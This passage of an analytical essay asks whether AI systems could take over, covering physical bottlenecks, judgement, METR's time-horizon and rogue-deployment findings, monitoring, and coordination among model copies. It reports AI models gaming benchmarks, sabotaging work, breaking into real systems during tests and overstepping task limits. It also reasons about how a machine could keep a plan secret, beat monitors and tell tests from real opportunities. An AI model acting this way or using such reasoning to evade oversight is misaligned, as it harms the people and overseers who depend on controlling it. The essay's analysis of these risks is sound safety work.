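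Gathering scattered facts can also arouse suspicion. In replies to comments on his essay, Lee predicts that if a stranger asked many people at one company oddly specific questions, the company would probably realize something was wrong and tell its staff to stop answering.

### Designs that hardly need testing

Lee's argument about trial and error was partly a response to Bostrom, who suggests in *Superintelligence* that an AI might secretly manufacture swarms of microscopic robots. Lee isn't sure such robots are physically possible. If they are, he thinks building them would take years of experiments and machinery as expensive as the equipment in the most advanced chip factories.

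Lee put this to Bostrom in October 2023. Bostrom accepted that it was a challenge but suggested that a more intelligent designer could get round it. Some molecular structures work only if the designer has measured certain quantities precisely, but a more intelligent designer could search the enormous range of possible structures for one that would work whatever the exact values are. He compared such a structure to Lego, whose bricks click into place without anybody measuring them.

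Lee had a similar exchange with his readers about rockets. He argued that a million fast AIs could design a rocket much sooner than people could, but somebody would still have to build and test it. One reader objected that enough computing power could in principle replace the tests with simulation. Lee answered that every simulation leaves things out, and engineers can tell whether they left out the right things only by comparing it with a physical test. A supplier might also send a part that doesn't match its specification. The reader replied that past tests already supply much of the necessary data. Engineers design skyscrapers without building prototypes first, because they can simulate everything that matters and get the building right the first time. A machine trying to outmanoeuvre people could also run some physical tests, as long as it needed few enough of them and could run them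 fast enough.

A few quick tests might be enough. But the skyscraper stands up the first time because generations of builders have tested steel and concrete, and Lego bricks click together because somebody at the factory measured them carefully. In a new field, designers can't reliably choose robust parts because nobody yet knows which parts are robust. Bostrom's reply is therefore more convincing for designs close to existing ones than for the unprecedented microscopic robots he was defending.

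### What intelligence can't hurry

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), gives a more general account of these limits. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic and expects AI to transform science, so he isn't looking for reasons to dismiss it. He asks what would hold back a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of AI instances that are each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner, and lists five factors:

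- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Physicists have plenty of theories about fundamental particles but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are inherently unpredictable. Even a very powerful AI could forecast a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can.
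- People impose constraints, including the rules on clinical trials and their own reluctance to change habits.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Amodei guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because scientists have to repeat some experiments an "irreducible" number of times to learn what they can't deduce. But he also thinks many discoveries needed only somebody to have the idea. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. A more intelligent researcher might have saved most of those years.

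Human constraints would probably delay a takeover the least of the five factors. Amodei assumes an AI that respects the law, while a machine trying to seize power could skip the permits. That would save time but increase the risk of discovery, since an unlicensed experiment can attract the police.

Amodei also expects intelligence to get round many of these limits eventually, for example by developing laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals. A contributor to *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the essay, goes further and doubts that anyone can be confident a given bottleneck has no way round it. Far more thinking than any civilisation has ever devoted to a subject might find one. That is a good reason not to call these bottlenecks permanent, but the way round usually has to be built too. A bigger particle accelerator, for example, produces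 no data until it is finished.

### Learning once and copying the result

When a technician retires, her replacement has to learn the job. AI instances can avoid much of this repetition. An instance that has learned something can write it down for the others, and developers can train the lesson into the model so that every later copy starts with it. If one instance takes ninety days to find out how long a filament lasts, a million instances can use the result the next day.

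OpenAI relied on this kind of sharing in its work on fluid equations, which it describes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on a related problem, the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's viscosity. After they solved it, OpenAI's researchers moved agents from other problems and gave them the solution as a starting point. Later the researchers used a coding tool to collect the most useful insights from each group of agents and passed them to other groups. A human mathematician joining the project would have needed time to study the Euler solution before using it.

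Sharing knowledge is useful when a fact that is true in one place is also true elsewhere. A filament that works in New Jersey also works in Japan, and a fault in a common type of pump probably occurs wherever that type is in use. But knowing which haulier in Rotterdam never turns up on Fridays is useless in Santos. Hayek wrote in 1952 that a merchant's special knowledge can't be "acquired once and for all" (quoted in Cafe Hayek, *Quotation of the day 3803*, 2022).

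The amount of work depends on how quickly the facts go out of date. Suppose running a port depends on 10,000 local facts, and each stays true for 100 days on average. About 100 of them then expire every day, and somebody has to find out what has replaced them. For a thousand ports, that means 100,000 new facts a day for as long as the ports stay open, and copying knowledge from one port to another hardly reduces the number. People already do this work, mostly without noticing. AI instances assigned to each port could do it too, if they had cameras and records and if the people there answered them honestly. Machines in control would therefore have to keep gathering local knowledge, because they couldn't collect it all before taking control.

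Copying also spreads mistakes. Cotton thread gave Edison his first promising carbon lamp. If one instance had tested it once and told a million others that it didn't work, perhaps none of them would have tried it again.

### A proof and a protein

Trial and error is easy in mathematics because an agent can try an argument, find the flaw and try another without waiting for anything outside the computer. The roughly 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem found their proof in 88 hours. That is at most 880,000 hours of work, or about a century for one agent running day and night. Translating the proof into a form that a computer could check took another 17 hours. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The work involved minimal exposure, since the agents read from a stored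 copy of the internet and didn't need to order or build anything.

This result limits Lee's argument that in most fields AI-generated text can only summarise what is already known, and that new knowledge comes from interacting with the outside world. Mathematics is an important exception, and parts of software may be another, because a computer can check whether a program does what its specification requires.

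Protein design depends much more on physical tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that laboratory tests in November 2026 found evidence that proteins based on the model's designs bound to five different targets. Binding means that the new protein sticks to a chosen protein, which is often an early step towards a drug. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) gives the count as 35 of 322 designs, or about 11 per cent. Specialised models, rather than GPT-6, supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, 2026). eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* puts the usual success rate in industry at 10 to 15 per cent. In Anthropic's experiment, 354 of 1,320 designs bound, or 27 per cent.

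A success rate of 11 per cent is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because a laboratory can test many designs at once. If each design had an independent 11 per cent chance of working, a batch of twenty would have about a 90 per cent chance of containing at least one that worked. Better guesses have also reduced the number of tests needed. Shanehsazzadeh notes that early projects screened between 10,000 and 100,000 designs to find any that bound, while recent methods need only tens or hundreds. This is good evidence for Bostrom's view that a better designer needs fewer experiments. Another of OpenAI's tests also supports it. The model redesigned the binding parts of six existing antibody fragments, and Phoenix reports that 128 of the 182 designs bound, or 70 per cent, as one would expect if designs close to something familiar are more likely to work.

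A more serious problem is that success varied widely between targets. In Shanehsazzadeh's results, 72 of 90 designs bound to a receptor called TREM2, while none of the 90 designs for a bacterial protein called MBP bound to it. If every design had a 27 per cent chance of binding, 90 failures in a row would almost never happen. The MBP designs must have failed for some shared reason, so another 90 made in the same way might well have failed too. Claude's computer predictions gave little warning of this, with typical scores of 0.68 to 0.70 for the three least successful targets and 0.72 for two of the targets where Claude did well. Shanehsazzadeh concludes that only laboratory tests can show which targets have worked. A machine whose plans depended on one particular protein couldn't rely on a good average success rate.

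Showing that a protein binds is only an early step. Nobody tested whether Claude's proteins had any useful effect after they bound, and finding out would take further rounds of experiments on cells, animals or people.

AI can speed up some of those rounds. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes an automated laboratory, built with Ginkgo Bioworks, in which GPT‑5 proposed experiments, ran them and used the results to choose the next ones. The project cut the cost of producing a protein by 40 per cent. Laboratories like this run more experiments at once and shorten the wait between rounds, but they can't make cells grow faster.

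Physical experiments could also make a machine's work more visible. Anthropic had to send Claude's designs to two outside companies, which made the proteins and measured whether they bound. A machine trying to test something dangerous would have to order the work from a similar company, where somebody might ask what it was for, or get control of a laboratory.

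## Would a machine have the judgement to plan a takeover?

A laboratory test can show whether a protein binds, but not whether a plan that depends on the protein is worth pursuing. Deciding that takes judgement, as does deciding which facts matter, whom to trust and when to give up. People don't expect everyone who is good at calculation to have this judgement. AI systems are now extremely good at calculation, broadly defined to include writing software and proving theorems. It is less clear that they have the judgement to use those skills well in a contest with people.

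### Reckoning and judgment

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished reckoning from judgment in his book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence: Reckoning and Judgment* (2019). He defined reckoning as manipulating representations, such as words, numbers or pixels, without understanding what they are about. He thought every AI system up to then did only this, whether it followed hand-written logic or learned from data. In *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, a Scientific American essay from the same year, he described judgment as a seasoned ability to think with an open mind and act with consideration. A system with judgment has to deal with the world itself, not just its inputs, and when the two conflict, it has to go by how the world actually is.

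Keer's *Let’s try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022), a review of the book, quotes one of Smith's examples. A user tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in a certain slot, but a trickster swaps the stick just before the computer runs the command, so the file goes to the wrong stick. A person might fall for the same trick, but she would know that she had meant one particular stick and could look for it if something seemed odd. The computer has no way to distinguish that stick from "whatever is in the slot".

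Cantwell Smith also imagined seeing his coffee cup leap two inches into the air. He wouldn't believe it, because he knows that cups don't do that. He would suspect that he had blinked or that somebody had jostled the desk, and he would look for the mistake. Sometimes the mistake is in a person's whole way of dividing up a situation, and judgment includes noticing that too. He thought this was why people leave children in the care of adults, since a child left in charge could do everything he was told and still let something terrible happen.

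He also required that the system have something at stake and care about getting things right. In his account, judgment also involves prudence, wisdom and even virtue. Keer found it hard to tell which parts of this describe a specific mechanism and which stand in for a theory nobody has yet. That makes the idea difficult to test as a whole.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, a friend of Cantwell Smith's, wrote after his death that AI researchers still hadn't begun to work out how to build judgment. Her tribute, *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, also quotes the philosopher Margaret Boden: "The robots won't take over because they couldn't care less."

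A takeover doesn't require everything on Cantwell Smith's list, so Boden's remark isn't decisive. Plenty of people have seized power without virtue. A machine wouldn't need to care, in the sense of feeling that something matters, just as it wouldn't need a conscious will. But it would need to notice when a description of its situation was false, or when its plan relied on something that had stopped being true. For example, the takeover could fail if the machine counted on a general who was only pretending to help. It would also need enough prudence to foresee how people would react to its actions.

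Researchers can test these abilities by observing a machine's behaviour, without settling whether it really understands anything. A machine would only have to judge better than its opponents, or well enough to benefit from its other advantages. That is a lower standard than Cantwell Smith's ideal, which people themselves often fail to meet.

### Does it pay to plan far ahead?

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that better judgement about the distant future might not help even a very intelligent machine much. They expect AI to surpass people in many creative and technical fields, and they accept for the sake of argument that somebody could build an AI able to carry out strategies lasting years. But they doubt that such an AI would have much advantage over people with AI tools of their own.

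They distinguish short-term goals from long-term ones by how soon anyone can evaluate the result. An engineer can test a bridge design before anyone builds the bridge, but nobody can be confident that a company's ten-year strategy is good until the company has tried it. Taking over the world is a long-term goal in this sense, since it might involve founding companies, winning political campaigns in several countries and hiding laboratories.

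Barak and Edelman expect intelligence to help less over longer periods, as happens in weather forecasting. Better models have greatly improved forecasts for the next few days, but their advantage over simple methods shrinks for more distant dates, until even the best model does no better than a rule of thumb. Barak and Edelman expect the same of companies and countries, where many hard-to-predict people affect one another. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to concentrate on questions of middling difficulty because extra effort is wasted on the very easy and the hopeless ones.

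Barak and Edelman also point to scores from the Swedish army's entrance tests. Male doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, while the chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 above and mayors about 0.6. Yet the chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. If leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scorers, about three standard deviations above average.

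Long-term strategy is also hard to learn by trial and error. Suppose a machine receives a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a dead end. About 35 per cent of its attempts will get through ten steps, but only about 0.5 per cent will get through fifty, so on the longer task it will rarely receive a reward to learn from. It also can't return a country to an earlier state and try another policy, the way a chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move.

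Barak and Edelman therefore compare a long-term AI with people who have short-term AIs, not with people on their own. They imagine two companies, one run by a person with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. Both have superb engineers, so the second has an advantage only if its AI chief executive can find strategies too intricate for anyone to explain, like a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only once you have worked through a vast number of replies. They think the real world is too unpredictable for such strategies to be much use.

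### Growth and short steps

In a long online discussion of the essay, one critic objected that Barak and Edelman had misapplied chaos theory. The atmosphere is chaotic within bounds. Temperatures vary, but they don't keep rising from one week to the next, and today's weather soon stops being useful for forecasting. Wealth and technology, by contrast, have grown for centuries and don't seem close to a limit, so an advantage in either can grow over time.

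Suppose two companies start at the same size, and one grows by 20 per cent a year and the other by 30 per cent. After twenty years the first is about 38 times its original size and the second about 190 times. The faster company ends up about five times as large as the other without having predicted any events in that time.

Barak replied that the future has a predictable part and a noisy part. A simple rule captures the predictable part about as well as a complicated one, and nobody can predict the noise. People already know simple rules such as "build up resources early", so a machine wouldn't gain much by knowing them too. But this answers only the claim that the machine would be a better planner. If it grew faster because its workers were cheaper or its engineering was better, it could win with a plan that everyone understood. Barak and Edelman would have to show that people with AI tools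 could grow as fast, which doesn't follow from the world being unpredictable.

Other critics thought that a machine could reach a distant goal with short-term skills. If it had no advantage in elaborate strategy, it could instead break into a computer, check that this had worked, and then decide what to do next. A reader of the essay also pointed out that a machine would need to find only one strategy that people couldn't match, while the essay's title implies that there are none.

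Lenin's rise to power gives this reply some support, since it suggests that recognising an opportunity takes judgement but not the ability to see years ahead. In January 1917 he told an audience in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution. By November he was leading the Russian government. He had forecast the timing badly, but he recognised the opportunity when it came and had a party ready to use it.

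Critics were also unimpressed by the Swedish scores, because running a company draws on experience and on abilities that an army test doesn't measure, and boards don't always choose the best candidate. Barak answered that leadership depends heavily on fit, as when Steve Jobs succeeded at Apple after his company NeXT had struggled. The scores suggest that a machine wouldn't become a great leader just by processing information faster, but like Grace's income figures, they are poor evidence about a machine far outside the human range.

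The essay argues most convincingly against the idea that a machine could foresee every countermove. Its claim that people would keep pace with the machine is less convincing, partly because it assumes their AI tools would do what they wanted. "Stop intruders" is a hard goal to specify completely, and the tools might even help the attacker, depending on whether AIs would cooperate with one another.

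One part of the argument is out of date. In 2022 Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, had achieved very little outside games and other simple settings. Developers have since used it to train agents that finish software projects lasting days.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of this progress. METR first pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, with bonuses for speed or success. Some people give up, submit a wrong answer or run out of time after eight hours, according to the review *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed. If one person succeeded in one hour and another in four, the length would be two hours, the square root of one times four.

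AI agents then attempt the same tasks. The suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). For each agent, METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent with a horizon of twelve hours has an even chance of finishing a task that takes a skilled person twelve hours, though the agent may take much less time.

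GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50 minutes and o3 reached nearly two hours. Later that year, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, according to the forum post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. The interval was wide partly because the test suite had too few long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, after METR corrected an earlier figure of about 14.5 hours. It also reports that the horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, with a plausible range of 104 to 158 days.

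If that rate continued, horizons would reach a working year of 2,000 hours a little over two and a half years after Opus 4.6. That would take between seven and eight more doublings, and nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. As of October 2026, METR had not published horizons for several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so the latest figure probably understates what agents can do.

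Cheating, by contrast, inflates the figures. On tasks longer than eight hours, according to Metavert, reviewers judged at least 16 per cent of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate. A 50 per cent success rate is also a low standard for a conspiracy. An agent that succeeded at half its tasks would complete ten in a row, without retries, less than once in a thousand attempts. Software usually allows retries, but an agent that offered a bribe to the wrong official might not get a second chance.

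The time horizon is also a poor measure of judgement. Each task has a clear goal and a way to score the result, and nobody is trying to make the agent fail. A long task can consist of thousands of small steps that an agent can check as it goes. For example, an agent copying the behaviour of a complex program without seeing its code can compare its version with the original. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) notes that agents can finish projects like this that would take people weeks, but found them significantly weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of what an opponent might do.

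### Running a business and predicting events

Running a business provides less helpful feedback than writing a program, because customers rarely explain why they didn't buy. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had four days of internet access and $5,000, and was told to make as much money as possible. It earned nothing in any of four runs. Many capable people might also earn nothing if they had to start from scratch in four days, so the test is better evidence that the agent can't get rich quickly than that it lacks general business sense. The result still matters for Karnofsky's scenario, because his machines begin by earning a fortune online.

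In another experiment, the company Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a shop in San Francisco. The AI ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. It also scheduled staff so badly that the shop had to close for three days. The mistake with the seat covers resembles Cantwell Smith's example of the USB stick. The system seems to have treated the covers as ordinary stock and lost track of what they were for.

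AI models had already done better in a simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench* (2025), a model starts with $500 and runs an imaginary vending machine, ordering stock from suppliers by email and setting prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, while the one person who tried it finished with about $840. But the model's results varied widely. In one run it decided to close the business, and when the simulation kept charging its daily fee of $2, it tried to report this to the FBI as a cybercrime. A good average would not be enough for a takeover if one failure like that could ruin the plan.

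Forecasting contests test another part of judgement and bear directly on Barak and Edelman's argument. In ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people and AI models estimate the probabilities of future events. Each forecast is scored by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25.

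In October 2025 the institute reported that superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts, had an average difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081, where lower is better. The best AI model averaged 0.101. By extending the trend, the institute estimated that models would catch up around November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028.

Matching people at forecasting wouldn't settle the argument, since Barak and Edelman don't deny that machines can do it. If they are right, machines will stop improving soon afterwards on questions about the distant future, because much better forecasts aren't possible. It would be strong evidence against their view if machines went on to beat the best people by a wide margin on questions several years ahead. Even then, the skill might not carry over to planning a takeover, because people who discovered the plan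 would try to defeat it, whereas the events in a forecasting contest don't change in response to the forecast.

### Starting a rogue deployment and keeping it going

The most direct evidence about planning comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' written reasoning, as well as private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could have started a rogue deployment between 16 February and 16 March 2026, and how hard it would have been to stop.

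METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. It said they couldn't have hidden a sizeable deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR also knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The agents' known misconduct was mostly aimed at finishing a difficult task or appearing to have finished it.

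Agents are good at tasks with a clear result, such as starting a small deployment. Keeping one going would require a long series of sensible decisions, and a coherent explanation when people investigated. In METR's tests, agents made mistakes that a competent person probably wouldn't have made. Some gave justifications that didn't make sense, and some checked on their own sabotage in ways that attracted attention.

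Anthropic's best internal models also did little better than chance at telling good plans from bad ones, 80,000 Hours reports. A METR researcher who spent three weeks at the company playing the part of a hostile AI wrote down 16 strategies that would work against its monitoring and 16 that wouldn't, and the models had to sort them. Recognising a good plan is usually easier than inventing one, so the result suggests that the models are bad at planning too. But the test was small. Random guessing would get 16 of the 32 right, give or take about three, so the test could have missed a modest ability. The models might also have had the ability without showing it.

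METR acknowledges that any company could have withdrawn from the study without the public finding out, and could remove private information from the report. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that weren't especially relevant. It stands by its conclusions, but expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

AI agents did become more dangerous that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. In October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July 2026. Anthropic argued in part that a model would have to get a great many things right to cause such harm.

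METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to give the models good aims. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

AI's weakness at strategy is reassuring only while it lasts, and AI companies are trying hard to remove it. A company would pay a great deal for an agent that could form a strategy, notice when the strategy was failing and change it. 80,000 Hours expects AI to become good at strategy eventually, but says nobody knows whether scaling up current methods will be enough or whether it will take new kinds of data and training. Epoch AI tried leading models on its own work in November 2026, and none met its standard for an employee,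 so the weakness probably still remained then.

### Mistaking the world for a simulation

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents that closely resemble Cantwell Smith's examples. It had given Claude models cybersecurity tests and told them their surroundings were simulated. But a configuration mistake gave the models access to the internet, and they broke into real systems belonging to outsiders. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

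Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. They kept relying on a description of the world after meeting facts that contradicted it, whereas Cantwell Smith's coffee drinker gives up the description. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents, which fits a failure of judgement better than a plot.

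The models had some excuse, because the people in charge had told them they were in a simulation, and this was believable given how much of their time AI models spend in tests. A pilot in a flight simulator would also need strong evidence before deciding that the aircraft was real. But the models carried on when they should have stopped to check, since even moderate evidence that a situation is real is reason to do so when a mistake could harm strangers.

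A machine attempting a takeover would face the same problem in a harder form. Companies can stage false opportunities to see whether a model will misbehave, and the machine would have to tell these from real ones even though the testers were doing their best to make them look identical. If it treated every opportunity as a trap, it would never act, but if it mistook a trap for a real opportunity, it would expose itself, and its developers could retrain it or shut it down.

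### Would poor judgement stop a machine from trying?

A machine with poor judgement is less likely to succeed at a takeover, but no less likely to attempt one. It might even be more likely to try, because a machine that can't tell a good plan from a bad one, like a person who plans a hopeless coup, may not realise that it is going to lose. It could still do serious harm before anyone stopped it.

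Failed attempts would also warn people and give them a chance to improve their defences. Anthropic's risk report similarly argues that a misaligned model would probably try more than once, and that monitoring would probably catch at least one attempt. That is reasonable to expect of a reckless machine, but much less so of one with good judgement, which might do nothing suspicious for years and then act once.

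As AI systems' judgement improves, failed takeover attempts could become rarer either because developers have given the systems better aims or because the systems have learned to wait. Outside observers would be unable to tell the difference for a while, so a year without failed attempts would be weaker evidence of safety in a capable model than in a less capable one.

None of this rules out a machine with the judgement to plan a takeover. Cantwell Smith wrote that no current or upcoming approach to AI he could see had started on the problem of judgement, but he expected that people would one day have to live with synthetic intelligent creatures. Barak and Edelman argue that better judgement about the far future would give a machine little advantage, not that a machine couldn't have it. The 2026 tests found a weakness in particular models, which was greatest where developers had the least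 feedback for training.

Cantwell Smith feared that people would rely on reckoning systems in situations that called for judgement. Machines' poor judgement would not prevent this passive loss of control.

In a group that wants to seize power, one member can sometimes correct another's bad judgement by objecting. Instances of a single model might not correct one another in this way, because they share the same training and would tend to make the same mistakes. A million of them could wrongly agree that the time had come to act.

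## Could machines act together against people?

In his scenario on Cold Takes, Karnofsky assumes that AIs would cooperate with each other, but human conspirators find it hard to cooperate even when they all want the same thing. Whether machines would have the same trouble depends on which of the reasons people find it hard also apply to them.

### Why groups often fail to act

The economist Mancur Olson explained one reason in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a thousand shipowners would each gain £10,000 if the government deepened a channel, and a campaign would succeed if each gave £100. Together they would spend £100,000 and gain £10 million. But an owner benefits from the deeper channel whether or not he has paid. If his contribution raises the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, it is worth only £10 to him, so he keeps his £100. The others reason the same way,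 so the government does not deepen the channel.

For each member, contributing pays only when:

rise in the chance of success × gain > cost of contributing

Olson concluded that large groups seldom act on a common interest unless they can force members to contribute or offer something that only contributors receive. Small groups are more likely to act because one member's share of the gain may be large enough to make contributing worthwhile.

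A rebellion has a further difficulty, which is that the rebels are punished if it fails. Suppose a soldier who joins a mutiny gains G if it succeeds and suffers a penalty L if it doesn't, while a soldier who stays out gets neither. If p is the chance of success, joining pays when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, which means:

p > L ÷ (G + L)

If the gain and the penalty are equal, he should join when success is more likely than not. If the penalty is nine times the gain, he needs to be more than 90 per cent sure of success.

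A soldier's chance of success in a mutiny depends on how many others join, and each of them faces the same choice. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Suppose the mutiny needs 60 of the garrison's 100 soldiers. A soldier who expects 80 to join should join them, but if he expects the others to stay out, he should stay out too. The garrison can therefore switch from obedience to revolt when the soldiers' expectations of one another change, even if their opinions of the officers do not. That is why Karnofsky expects rebels to stay quiet for a long time and then move together.

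The penalty for an AI agent might be shutdown or retraining. An agent that would stop running at the end of its task anyway might have little to lose, unless it cared about what later copies would do. Developers can't count on the threat of punishment to deter such an agent.

### Perri 6's answer to Kevin Warwick

Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, predicted in the 1990s that machines would come to rule people because they would be more intelligent. In *Ethics, Regulation and the New Artificial Intelligence, Part I* (2001), Perri 6 objected on sociological grounds that intelligence alone wouldn't be enough, because ruling also takes collective action, which depends on institutions.

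The plotters of a military coup, for example, need to know whose orders to follow, how they will share power afterwards and what will happen to anyone who deserts. Officers who have served together for twenty years can settle these questions through rank, reputation and favours owed. A thousand equally clever strangers would have to invent ways to settle them, which would be hard to do in secret.

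Twenty-five years later, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) supports much of this. After experiments on groups of Claude agents, the company concluded that neither greater intelligence nor good behaviour in individual agents naturally produces coordination. People rely on norms, reputation and courts to decide whom to trust. Agents have read about all of these but don't yet have equivalents. An agent that cheats another doesn't lose standing, and the victim has nowhere to complain.

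It now seems less plausible that machines would have to solve the problem of collective action the way people do. An army needs ranks and punishments partly because soldiers have their own families and ambitions. Copies of one program may not have such separate interests. Machines can also use existing institutions, including company hierarchies, contracts and the systems programmers use to share code.

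Perri 6 thought the more important questions were which socially significant decisions people should delegate to machines, and who would be responsible when those decisions went wrong. These questions matter even if machines never act together against people, and they have become more pressing as companies hand more work to agents.

### Do copies escape the problem?

The argument that copies would cooperate easily starts from their shared training. If every instance of a model wants the same outcome, and doesn't care which instance brings it about, Olson's problem would disappear completely. No instance would have a reason to leave the work to the others, and they would have no gains to divide or terms to negotiate.

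Copies might also find the coordination game easier. A soldier has to guess what his comrades will do, but a copy can use its own choice to predict theirs. If it decides to join, the others probably have too. Success then no longer depends on a thousand separate guesses, because the copies will mostly join or stay out together.

But two instances that each want to finish their own task, or earn their own reward, want the same kind of thing without wanting the same outcome. Francis I of France and the emperor Charles V both wanted Milan, and they couldn't both have it. Anthropic had agents play repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Although the agents could talk to one another and were similar enough to predict one another, they all settled on the same strategy and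 then all betrayed at the same time, which ruined their scores.

Instances of the same model also stop being identical as soon as they start work. One may have spent a week working in a bank's computer systems while another answered questions about gardening. Their users have given them different instructions, and each has information the others lack. The more a plan depends on that information, the less an instance can predict what the others will do from what it would do itself.

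Groups of agents also have trouble pooling what they know. In another of Anthropic's experiments, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and each of the facts favouring the right one was known to only one agent. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85 per cent of cases, and groups of the other models in only 17 to 36 per cent. Human committees make the same mistake, because discussion tends to settle on what everybody already knows. A conspiracy of machines could fail in this way if only one instance noticed a trap and it didn't insist that the others take the warning seriously.

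### Can a thousand agents keep a secret?

A plan to take control would have to stay hidden until it was too late to stop. Suppose 1,000 agents know about it and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of giving it away, for example by mentioning it in a log or confessing when asked. If the chances are independent, the probability that the plan stays secret is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. With 100 agents it would be about 90 per cent, and with 10,000 about 0.005 per cent.

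Correlation between the agents makes the plan much more likely to stay secret. If the agents are so alike that either all of them give the plan away or none does, it stays secret 99.9 per cent of the time, however many agents there are. If they instead form ten blocs of 100, and each bloc behaves as one agent, the probability that it stays secret is 0.999 to the tenth power, or about 99 per cent.

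All three cases average one leak per plan, but the leaks are distributed differently. Independent agents often produce one or two leaks, and one is enough to ruin the plan. Perfectly correlated agents almost never leak, but when they do, all thousand leak at once.

Real instances are somewhere between these extremes. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so even two copies with identical instructions may answer differently. Developers can take advantage of this by repeating a test many times. If a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing its plan each time a tester puts it in a certain situation, 5,000 repetitions give her a better than 99 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Each test can start with no memory of the earlier ones, which isn't possible with a human suspect. But repetition won't help if the model would reveal its plan only in situations the tester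 hasn't thought of.

An AI monitor can also fail for the same reasons as the agents it watches. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, Anthropic uses Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 to monitor its internal agents, which are also Claude models. Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on groups of AI systems, argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that monitors should always be different models from the agents, and ideally come from a different family, because whatever causes the agents to misbehave might otherwise affect the monitors too.

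### All choosing the same road

Copies of a machine are good at doing the same thing at once, but a takeover would mostly require them to do different things. Some would have to maintain the power supply while others dealt with the army. When identical agents face the same choice and have no way to tell themselves apart, they tend to choose the same option.

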